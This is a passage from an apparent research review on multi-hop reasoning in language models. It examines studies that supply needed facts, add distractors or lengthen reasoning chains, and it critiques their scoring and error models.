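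Training on invented facts can still improve how a model handles real ones. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about fictional worlds, and the models then did significantly better on real question sets. The fictional facts could not have supplied the real answers, so Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine facts. But some of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, as probably happened when Ma and Hewitt's model improved on HotpotQA.

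## Putting all the needed facts in the prompt

If the prompt contains every fact a question needs, the model doesn't have to recall them. Any remaining error comes from how the model reads, selects or combines the facts, or from the test itself. All of the model's own errors count as reasoning failures here, even simple ones like overlooking a sentence.

Supplying the needed facts removes most errors. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 1,200 questions of two to four hops. Its average token F1 was 21.6% closed-book and 88.1% when it was given ten documents that included all the needed ones.

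The errors that remain depend on how the text presents the facts. The models Detkov and colleagues tested could combine two facts perfectly when the prompt stated them plainly, but ordinary passages are harder. In *SupportChain* (2026), a small model answered questions from passages that a search system had found. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, it had every needed passage for most of the questions it got wrong. In one case, it took the wrong leader from a passage about a meeting on another date, then answered with the bridge entity, Gorbachev, instead of Pope John Paul II.

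Even with the passages in the prompt, a model must still recall general knowledge that they leave out, such as that an ambassador holds a government position.

### Two documents in two languages

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents, each containing one of the facts needed to answer a question. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document names the actress, Shirley Temple, and the second describes her later career.

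Meng and colleagues started with 1,000 HotpotQA questions from Tang, Ng and Tung's *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020), which used a trained model to split them into sub-questions. They removed every question that their models could answer with one document or none, which left 182. They then translated the questions and documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

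The main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the prompt told it to answer without explaining. Its F1 was 54.8% when everything was in English. Averaged over the five languages, its F1 was 45.7% when both documents were in the language of the question. Changing the language of the first document lowered this average by about one point, but changing the language of the second, which contains the answer, lowered it by more than six.

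Meng and colleagues also asked each sub-question separately. When the model got the whole question wrong, it still answered both sub-questions correctly in 18% of cases with Chinese questions and documents, 14% when everything was in English, and at most 11% when the languages were mixed. In the remaining cases, it missed at least one sub-question, even though the document with its answer was in the prompt.

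The 18% is a share of the wrong answers, so it is not a compositionality gap, which is a share of the questions for which the model got both sub-questions right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, and for 9 of those 60 it had both sub-questions right. By Meng and colleagues' measure, that is 15%. If it also had both sub-questions right for 36 of the 40 questions it answered correctly, the compositionality gap is 9 out of 45, or 20%. The 18% also represents few cases, only about 33 even if Gemma had missed all 182 questions in Chinese.

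Models also answered some whole questions correctly after missing a sub-question. When the languages were mixed, the model had missed only the first sub-question in up to 33% of its correct answers to whole questions. Tang and colleagues had found the same pattern in older English-language systems. Meng and colleagues conclude that models can use the first document without being able to name the bridge entity when asked. Scoring may explain part of this, because the rate was highest for Chinese and Arabic, where a foreign name can have several spellings. A model that identified Shirley Temple but spelled her name differently from the gold answer could lose credit on the sub-question.

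The example question also has more than one correct answer. The gold answer is "Chief of Protocol", but the second document says that Temple was also ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in at least 29% of their HotpotQA sample, and the share in this test could be higher, because a filter like this one tends to keep questions with wrong gold answers.

### What the sub-questions give away

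Telling the model to think step by step fixed only some of the cases where it had both sub-questions right but the whole question wrong. Meng and colleagues then supplied the sub-questions in three stages. The model first answered who played Corliss Archer. Its answer went into the second sub-question, about the government position that Shirley Temple held. The last prompt showed both sub-questions with the model's answers and asked the whole question again. On these cases, F1 rose from 7.16% to 39.77%. (An earlier version of the paper reported a rise from 10.1% to 66.5%.)

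The procedure gives the model much more than the right sub-questions, so this result doesn't establish that the missing skill is finding them (decomposition). As *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) explains, the second sub-question includes the answer to the first, and its answer is also the answer to the whole question. In the cases Meng and colleagues selected, the model had answered both sub-questions correctly, so the last prompt should have contained the right answer, and the model only had to copy it.

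That makes 39.77% surprisingly low. Either the model often rejected its own correct answer, or the scoring penalized differences in wording. These were cases the model had already failed, so the starting score was low by design, and almost any change to the prompt would probably have fixed a few. Meng and colleagues treat the supplied sub-questions as a diagnostic upper bound. A cleaner test of decomposition would show the model both sub-questions without answers.

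### Larger models and written steps

Larger models can improve a lot by writing out their steps, even when no one supplies the sub-questions. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions of one to four hops. They gave each model exactly the paragraphs used to write the question, usually a total of no more than about 750 tokens. Another model judged the answers and accepted chemical synonyms.

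| Model | No documents | Needed paragraphs | Needed paragraphs, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 37.5% | 68.1% | 81.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 39.8% | 73.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 73.9% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | not tested |

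When GPT-4o was given paragraphs with the needed facts but didn't write out its steps, it missed nearly 44% of the questions. Telling it to reason step by step halved that error rate, although the instruction added no facts or sub-questions. Most of the errors this removed must have been reasoning failures, because GPT-4o already had the facts. Difficulty breaking questions into steps is therefore unlikely to be a fixed limit for a model of this size.

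The three strongest models still missed more than a quarter of the questions when given the paragraphs. Wrong gold answers cannot explain most of these misses. Astaraki and colleagues also let the models search for evidence in several rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the accepted answer to all but about 7% to 8% of the questions under at least one condition. They could therefore answer most of the questions they had missed with the paragraphs in the prompt.

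The prompt may have lowered the reasoning models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had reasoning turned on, but the explicit instruction tripled the length of its output and raised its accuracy by ten points. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have improved in the same way. The judge may also have graded answers more leniently if they included an explanation.

No published study appears to have run this design on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence is from Tao and colleagues, who tested three less powerful 2026 models. With the documents supplied, those models averaged 81% to 89% on the standard sets. Most of the models Meng and colleagues tested had only 8 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to leading models.

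### Familiar and invented names

When a passage is about something famous, a model may answer partly from memory even though the prompt contains the facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the real names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones. Rules kept each text consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. Each excerpt had twelve questions and ten invented versions.

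In one invented version, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938, and its Sovereign Pact Stability Council is formed in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11. Questions like this one require combining two facts, although this isn't a standard multi-hop test because each question uses only one excerpt.

The table gives overall accuracy, then the change in percentage points on questions whose answers changed with the names. Some of those questions required reasoning, and others only copying an answer from the text.

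| Model | Real | Invented | Change on reasoning questions | Change on copying questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 | −5.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 | −9.3 |

All nine models did worse on the reasoning questions with invented names. But three of the four models in the table lost almost as much, or more, when they only had to copy an answer. Much of the drop therefore has little to do with combining facts. More reasoning didn't remove the drop. GPT-OSS-20B had an overall gap of 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high.

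The models' wrong answers about the invented versions almost never matched the real-world answers. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's failures did. The rate was just as low for the four models that Tighidet and colleagues tested with the real names left in and only the numbers and dates changed. This suggests that the models were not simply skipping the text and stating the facts they remembered, since that should have produced many more matches.

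Memory could still help indirectly. A model that misreads a passage about the Apollo program may answer correctly anyway because it knows the history, but it can't do this when the names are invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error rate of 4.3% on the real texts and 7.7% on the invented ones. If this effect explained the whole difference, memory would be correcting a little under half of the model's reading errors.

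*SynthWorlds* found the opposite on true multi-hop questions, with models scoring higher when the names were invented. With all the needed documents supplied, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 88.1% with real names and 90.1% with invented ones, and GPT-OSS-20B's was 66.4% and 76.7%. GPT-OSS-20B did worse with invented names in *MemoReason*, however. *SynthWorlds* suggests that knowledge of the real world distracts models from the text.

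How the two studies made their texts may explain part of the disagreement. *MemoReason* started with real articles and replaced the names, while *SynthWorlds* first generated documents about the invented world and then put the real names in. In both studies, models did worse on the converted version, where awkward or inconsistent sentences are most likely. Scoring could also contribute, because real people often have several correct names, as Salma Hayek does. *SynthWorlds* scored answers by F1, while *MemoReason* used a judge that accepts equivalent answers.

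### Facts buried in a novel

The needed facts can be hard to find even when they are all in the prompt. For *NOVELHOPQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions about 83 public-domain novels. Each question draws on one to four paragraphs. Seven models answered with written steps, given either the needed paragraphs alone or a continuous excerpt of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens that contained them. The table shows average accuracy.

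| Hops | Needed paragraphs only | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 73.8% | 68.9% |

With only the needed paragraphs, scores fell by one point from one-hop to four-hop questions. With the long excerpts, they fell by almost 13 points. The models could combine the facts when the prompt contained little else, so most of the added errors come from finding the facts or keeping track of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two best models, fell from 96.2% on four-hop questions with the needed paragraphs to 78.6% with 128,000 tokens. No model got more than 7% right without the text, so memory of the novels contributed little.

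Gupta and colleagues say they tested long excerpts using only questions that all seven models could answer from the needed paragraphs. But they report removing just 37 to 42 of every 1,000 questions, while the weakest model missed about 90 to 100. Some errors in the long excerpts may therefore be on questions that were already too hard or faulty.

Gupta and colleagues describe four patterns of failure, with one example of each and no counts:

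- **Missing the last hop.** The model lists a torn decree, coded warnings and a fingerprint as evidence of a betrayal but leaves out a sentry's confession.
- **Confusing two characters.** It says Sir Percival secured a bridge, when it was Sir Galahad.
- **Combining only some of the evidence.** Asked for four malfunctions, it gives three and omits an overheating coil.
- **Drifting to another detail.** It includes a crimson sunset among four omens of a flood, in place of the sputtering lanterns.

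The first and third mistakes are both incomplete lists. Unlike the *Jaws* question, these questions don't require the answer to one hop to begin the next, so a model can name three malfunctions without knowing the fourth. The average gold answer grows from under 5 words for one hop to almost 11 for four, which gives a model more chances to leave something out, whether or not the reasoning is harder.

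The gold answer in the betrayal example also doesn't match the question. The question is which testimony finally confirmed the betrayal, which calls for the sentry's confession alone, but the gold answer lists all four pieces of evidence. A model that answered the question as worded could have been marked wrong.

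## Adding misleading text to the prompt

A distractor experiment starts with a prompt that contains every fact needed to answer a question. The experimenter then adds distractors and measures how far accuracy falls. If the model makes a new error, it may have chosen the wrong evidence or missed the right evidence in the longer prompt, or the added text may actually support another answer.

The kind of text matters. In the table, the prompt already states that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in 1946.

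| Added text | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A paragraph on the history of the tomato | Find the needed facts in a longer prompt |
| Similar text | A paragraph saying that Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws 2* | Tell the right film from the wrong one |
| A complete false chain | The *Jaws 2* paragraph, plus one giving Szwarc's year of birth | Tell the films apart when both lead to an answer |

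If the prompt contains only the *Jaws 2* paragraph, a model that picks Szwarc will find no birth year for him, which may lead it to recheck that step. A complete false chain supplies the year, so the model can avoid the error only by checking each hop against the wording of the question.

### Similar paragraphs and false chains

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared the last two kinds on HotpotQA. They changed one detail in a sub-question and had GPT-4 write paragraphs that answered the changed version. These paragraphs replaced some of the usual distractors, so the prompt did not get longer.

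One question is who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. According to the real paragraphs, the game is *Spy Hunter* and Adam Dawes created the remake. According to the false paragraphs, Jonathan Fields created the 2003 remake of *Road Blaster*, a 1983 combat game by Atari. GPT-4 answered correctly at first, but chose Fields once the false paragraphs were in the prompt.

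The comparison covered four language models, all now old. Three of them did worse with complete false chains than with similar paragraphs that did not link up. Llama 2 13B lost 15 points of F1 to the false chains and 7 to the unconnected paragraphs, while the larger Llama 2 70B lost 16 and 13. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more to the unconnected paragraphs. For most of these models, similar text caused much of the loss even without a complete chain.

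### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on NoisyBench, which adds distractors to eleven existing tests, including MuSiQue. Some distractors were random text, either documents or unrelated chat conversations. The hard distractors for MuSiQue were the irrelevant paragraphs that come with the benchmark. The table gives the MuSiQue scores.

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
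|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.7% | 69.4% | 45.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 74.0% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 72.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 68.0% | 60.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 8.1% |

Every model did worst with the hard distractors, but some of these drops are so large that they are difficult to believe. Lee and colleagues scored tests like MuSiQue by pass@8, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 37.4% would mean that all eight of its answers were wrong on more than 60% of the questions.

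Yet the ordinary MuSiQue prompt already includes these distractors. In a sample described in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), the median question came with 3 supporting paragraphs and 17 distractors, totaling about 1,700 words. Tao and colleagues' three 2026 models averaged 87.4% on MuSiQue with the documents supplied. Those models are newer, but a year of progress seems unlikely to account for a 50-point gap.

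*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* added 16 distractors to two-hop MuSiQue questions and found no such collapse in a small reasoning model. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on did at least as well with the distractors as without them. The exact-match score of Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 40% to an average of 23%.

The results in *Lost in the Noise* are also inconsistent. Qwen3-30B scores 22.2% on MuSiQue with hard distractors in the main results, but 46.5% as the untrained baseline in a later experiment. The evidence that similar text does more harm than random text is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the difference.

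The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, needs similar care. It comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is based on the harmonic mean of its scores on all eleven tests. The harmonic mean gives great weight to very low scores, so one tool-use score of 0.8% accounts for most of the drop. With an ordinary average, the model's average falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative loss of about 45%.

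Some distractor errors happen because the model overlooks the evidence. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, telling models which two documents contained the answer raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points when those documents were at the end of the prompt. The models still had to combine the facts themselves, so the instruction mostly helped them find the evidence. It also left fewer documents to compare, which may have made the rest of the task easier.

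### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times, sorted the five answers by length and compared the accuracy of short and long ones. Longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue without distractors, but with hard distractors they were less accurate on every benchmark the team examined.

Each comparison is between answers to the same question, so the link between long reasoning and errors cannot be explained just by hard questions producing both. But the mistake may cause the length, since a model that has missed the right paragraph may keep searching.

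One published trace could be read either way. The question asks for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue, and the gold answer is Fort Davis. The model soon identifies the state as Texas, then wanders through paragraphs on Tennessee, Nevada and the Great Lakes. It considers Fort Davis, objects that this is a town, and finally answers Austin, where it places Dell's headquarters. Perhaps it reasoned its way out of the right answer, or perhaps it went on so long because it never recognized the evidence it needed. (Models also write unneeded steps when nobody has added distractors.)

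Setting the amount of reasoning is a better way to test whether it affects accuracy than sorting answers by length. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used both methods. Its prompts said, for example, "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked for the number of fruits, which was always two.

The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, whichever method the researchers used. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it did not fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable.

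More reasoning therefore seems to have caused some of Claude's errors, while most of DeepSeek-R1's decline probably had another cause. Even this test is imperfect, because the researchers set the budget through the prompt and the models followed it only loosely. Counting two fruits is also very different from following a chain of facts. Lee and colleagues used only the sorting method, so their MuSiQue result does not show that longer reasoning caused the errors.

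They also found that models reasoned for longer and were less accurate when the distractors resembled the question more closely. Longer distractors did not produce longer reasoning. This fits the idea that models use the extra steps to check text that looks relevant.

### Rewarding the model for finding evidence

Training might teach models that follow the wrong text to pick out the right text. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three of their models on questions with distractors. In one version, the model earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In the other, it could also earn a "rationale-aware reward" (RARE) for copying or paraphrasing useful information into a marked part of its response, which a second model checked against a reference text.

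The table gives scores with hard distractors. The averages are harmonic means over all eleven tests.

| Model and test | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 17.5% | 22.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 24.6% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MuSiQue | 8.1% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average | 6.3% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
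| Qwen3-30B, MuSiQue | 46.5% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, average | 41.6% | 42.3% | 44.4% |

RARE raised the average by about two points more than the answer reward alone did. On MuSiQue, it helped the largest of the three models but hurt the other two. With random documents, all three models did better on MuSiQue with RARE, by 1 to 5 points. The paper's average for Qwen3-4B with random documents, 55.5%, appears to be a mistake, since the eleven scores average about 44.7%.

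During training with RARE, the share of traces that followed distractors fell, as Lee and colleagues intended. But most of the improvement on MuSiQue came from rewarding correct answers. Some of that improvement may have come from general practice at answering questions, because the training also raised scores on prompts without distractors.

### False facts and false chains in CRiT-QA

A model may do well on MuSiQue because it has memorized the facts or because the wrong answers are easy to rule out. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) changes MuSiQue to make both less likely. A language model replaced the answer to every hop with an invented one and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. The new gold answer is the one these counterfactual paragraphs support. The language model then wrote false chains, one branching off at each hop.

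The table shows this method applied to the earlier question about who succeeded the first President of Namibia. All the names below the first row are made up for illustration.

| Chain | Hop 1 | Hop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | First president: Sam Nujoma | Nujoma's successor: Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Counterfactual, now correct | First president: Tomas Veld | Veld's successor: Andre Morrow |
| False from hop 1 | First prime minister: Lukas Brandt | Brandt's deputy: Simon Hale |
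| False from hop 2 | First president: Tomas Veld | Veld's defence minister: Peter Oster |

All the final answers are people, so the model can't identify the correct one by type. It also has to keep checking after it finds Veld, because one false chain passes through him too.

Questions with more hops get more misleading text. A chain of *N* hops has *N* false versions, and the version that branches at hop *j* needs up to *N* − *j* + 1 new facts. The total is at most *N*(*N* + 1)/2 false facts, which is 3 for a two-hop question and 10 for a four-hop one. Lower scores on CRiT-QA's longer questions could therefore come from the additional misleading text as well as the extra hops.

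Yun and colleagues measured the two changes separately, using exact match.

| Material in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Counterfactual paragraphs | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Counterfactual paragraphs and false chains | 47.7% or 44.3% | 19.3% |

The paper gives two scores for Gemini in the full setting, 47.74% in this comparison and 44.27% in the main results. The lower one is better supported, because it equals the average of Gemini's scores on two-, three- and four-hop questions, weighted by the number of MuSiQue questions of each length listed in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni et al., 2025). Depending on which score is used, the false chains lowered Gemini's score by 3.1 or 6.6 points, while the counterfactual facts lowered it by 8.2. Qwen lost 5.5 points from the false chains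 and 10.2 from the counterfactual facts.

Yun and colleagues attribute the larger loss to models' difficulty ignoring memorized facts. This is plausible because the prompt contradicts what the model learned about a real country, but rewriting the paragraphs could also have made them less clear or introduced mistakes. Tighidet and colleagues found that models did worse on Wikipedia excerpts with invented names, yet hardly ever gave the real-world answer. Counting how often models' wrong answers on CRiT-QA match the original MuSiQue answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

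Exact match also makes all these scores look low. Given only the original supporting paragraphs, Gemini averaged 74.0% on token F1 but 59.1% on exact match.

### How much misleading text it takes

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the length of the prompt fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search found for the question but that did not contain the answer. The rest of the prompt was either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. They used three single-hop question sets and HotpotQA. Most of the models they tested were not reasoning models.

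Accuracy usually fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The paper measures this by dividing the accuracy lost between 0% and 10% hard distractors by the accuracy lost between 0% and 100%. If every distractor did equal harm, the result would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a single-hop dataset, it was 0.58 in 128,000-token prompts padded with the repeated sentences, so more than half of the loss came from the first tenth of the distractors.

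Each passage had about 100 to 150 tokens, so the prompt held roughly 1,000 passages, and the first 10% was about 100 misleading ones. An ordinary MuSiQue prompt has only 17 distractors. The result therefore does not mean that one or two misleading passages cause most of the harm.

Gao and colleagues explain the curve through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to one, so more attention to one passage leaves less for the others. If a token in a hard distractor receives *r* times as much attention as a filler token, and *p* is the share of hard distractors, the attention left for the needed passage is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + *p*(*r* − 1)).

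In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured an average *r* of about 340 in the parts of the model that retrieve information. By this formula, attention to the needed passage falls to 23% of its starting level when 1% of the distractors are hard, and to 3% when 10% are. Adding more hard distractors after that can reduce attention only slightly further. Accuracy does not follow attention exactly, but the formula explains why the curve flattens.

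It also predicts that removing some of the hard distractors should barely help. Gao and colleagues tested this on two small models by cutting a prompt from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, removing either hard distractors or random ones. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way, so most of the gain came from shortening the prompt. Removing hard distractors was clearly better than removing random ones only at 27,000 tokens, when just 3% of the remaining distractors were hard.

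The kind of irrelevant text in a prompt seems to matter less in newer models. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning about networks of linked items in long prompts, with five types of distractor, including essays, computer code and Wikipedia text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 41% and 50% with every type, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 72% and 88%. No two types differed significantly once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. This result is compatible with the harm that similar passages do, because essays and code do not suggest a competing answer.

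### When the wrong answer is reasonable

A wrong answer caused by misleading text is a reasoning failure only if the documents still support the gold answer better. The *Spy Hunter* example meets this condition. The question names Bally Midway as the developer, but the false paragraph says that Atari developed *Road Blaster*, so the answer "Jonathan Fields" is wrong on any careful reading.

Another of Bhuiya and colleagues' examples is less clear. The question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. According to a real paragraph, they played their home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which seats 3,677. In the false chain, they played their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500. The better answer is 3,677, because a paragraph identifies the Colisée as the home arena. But teams normally play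 some playoff games at home, so the documents conflict somewhat.

Bhuiya and colleagues checked for such problems by hand. They found no contradictions in a sample of 100 questions where they had changed a name. Of the 132 where they had changed another kind of word, they discarded 13. Participants in a user study had no difficulty finding the right answers among the real and false paragraphs. These results are good evidence that most of the models' errors were reasoning failures, although Bhuiya and colleagues note that they cannot guarantee that there were no contradictions.

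The newer studies relied more on automatic checks. Lee and colleagues had a language model reject generated distractors that changed the question or gave away the answer, and their filtering removed 2.7% of the samples. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove passages that contained the gold answer. This prevents a distractor from helping the model, but it doesn't remove passages that support a different valid answer. The audits of HotpotQA and MuSiQue found that many multi-hop questions have more than one valid answer.

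CRiT-QA is the most exposed to this problem, because a language model wrote both the correct chain and the false ones. Yun and colleagues told it to give the false chains different relations, such as "prime minister" in place of "president". If it wrote "first leader of Namibia" instead, the prompt would support two answers, and a model that chose the one marked wrong would have made no clear mistake. Yun and colleagues don't describe any human check for such cases. Their scoring would also give zero to a model that named both people and pointed out the conflict.

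## Making the chain longer

Because CRiT-QA adds misleading text along with hops, it can't isolate the effect of an extra hop on accuracy. A common argument is that each hop cuts the remaining accuracy by a fixed share, because it adds another chance of error. This argument depends on assumptions about how errors combine, which experiments can test.

### The chain-length formula

Trivedi and colleagues' estimate for MuSiQue is an example of the product rule. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and one wrong step ruins the answer, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The chain succeeds half the time when *p*ⁿ = 0.5, and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

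| Success per step | Steps until success falls to one half | Success on six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.5 | 73.5% |
| 99% | 69.0 | 94.1% |
| 99.9% | 692.8 | 99.4% |

When *p* is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can matter a lot on long tasks. They matter much less on a six-hop question, where raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only five points to overall accuracy.

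### *Faith and Fate*

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for compounding errors. It tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a task of picking numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on, but it still failed on larger ones.

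Dziri and colleagues also compared the models' written steps with the correct calculation. Correct operations on wrong inputs were usually more common than wrong operations on correct inputs. The trace that named Lyndon Johnson contains the more common kind of error, because it applied a correct step to the wrong birth year for Spielberg.

But a wrong step did not always lead to a wrong answer. When a model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, its steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized many of the products.

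They also proved a limit that allows for recovery. In it, *ε* is the chance of a new error at each step, and *c* is the chance of returning from a wrong value to the right one. A model is right after a step if it was right before and made no error, or if it was wrong before and recovered. If *s* is the chance of being right before the step, the chance of being right afterwards is (1 − *ε*)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*). Over a long chain, this chance approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*). The table shows the result for an error rate of 5%.

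| Chance of recovery per step | Success on six steps | Steps until success falls to one half | Success on a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.5% | 13.5 | 0% |
| 1% | 74.2% | 14.8 | 16.7% |
| 5% | 76.6% | Never | 50% |
| 20% | 83.6% | Never | 80% |

If a model recovers as often as it errs, its accuracy never drops below one half, however long the chain. Dziri and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they assume that *c* is far smaller than *ε*. In their proof, a model recovers only by luck, when a wrong input happens to give the right output. That is rare in multiplication but common in some factual questions. A model that thinks George Lucas directed *Jaws* will still give the right country of birth for the director, because Lucas and Steven Spielberg were both born in the United States. The proof also leaves out deliberate checking, which reasoning models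 often do in their traces.

### Which steps carry the risk

The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the product rule to single tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time, and much longer traces would almost always contain an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replies directly to LeCun and argues that most tokens carry almost no risk of error because the surrounding text determines them. Its formula assigns a high error rate to a few key tokens and a very low one to the rest.

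In a trace about *Jaws*, the key tokens would be those that spell out "Spielberg" and "1946". A wordier trace has no more of these, so it should not be much riskier. But an extra hop adds a key token, so this reply is a better defense of long traces than of long chains. It also combines other people's findings, and nobody has measured the formula's terms together on one benchmark.

Correction can also come from outside the trace. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for one move at a time, showed the model only what that move required, and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead. It finished the puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small, non-reasoning models.

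If each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one rival answer, and an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). With *p* at 99% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. But if the model is usually wrong, voting makes it less accurate. With *p* at 40%, the same three-vote lead picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

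A recall failure can easily be the kind of error that voting doesn't fix. If a model wrongly names Lucas in six tries out of ten, more votes make it more likely to settle on Lucas. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly say that voting helps with slips that vary between samples, but not with gaps in knowledge that affect every sample.

### Errors that cluster

The product rule also fails if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of the questions and gets each step right 90% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy on a single step is 95%, so by the product rule it should get 49% of 14-step questions right. It gets 61%, because it never fails on the easy half. As the chain gets longer, its score falls toward 50%.

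Asking the same questions twice would show that the errors are spread unevenly over the questions. If they were spread evenly, the model would get a 14-step question right both times in about 38% of cases (the square of its unrounded accuracy, which is about 0.61). In this example, it does so in 53% of cases.

The same problem has come up in research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, studied agents' success rates on tasks that METR, an AI evaluation organization, had timed with human workers. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the data well, which is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. In a footnote, he warned that a mix of easy and hard tasks could hide such a pattern.

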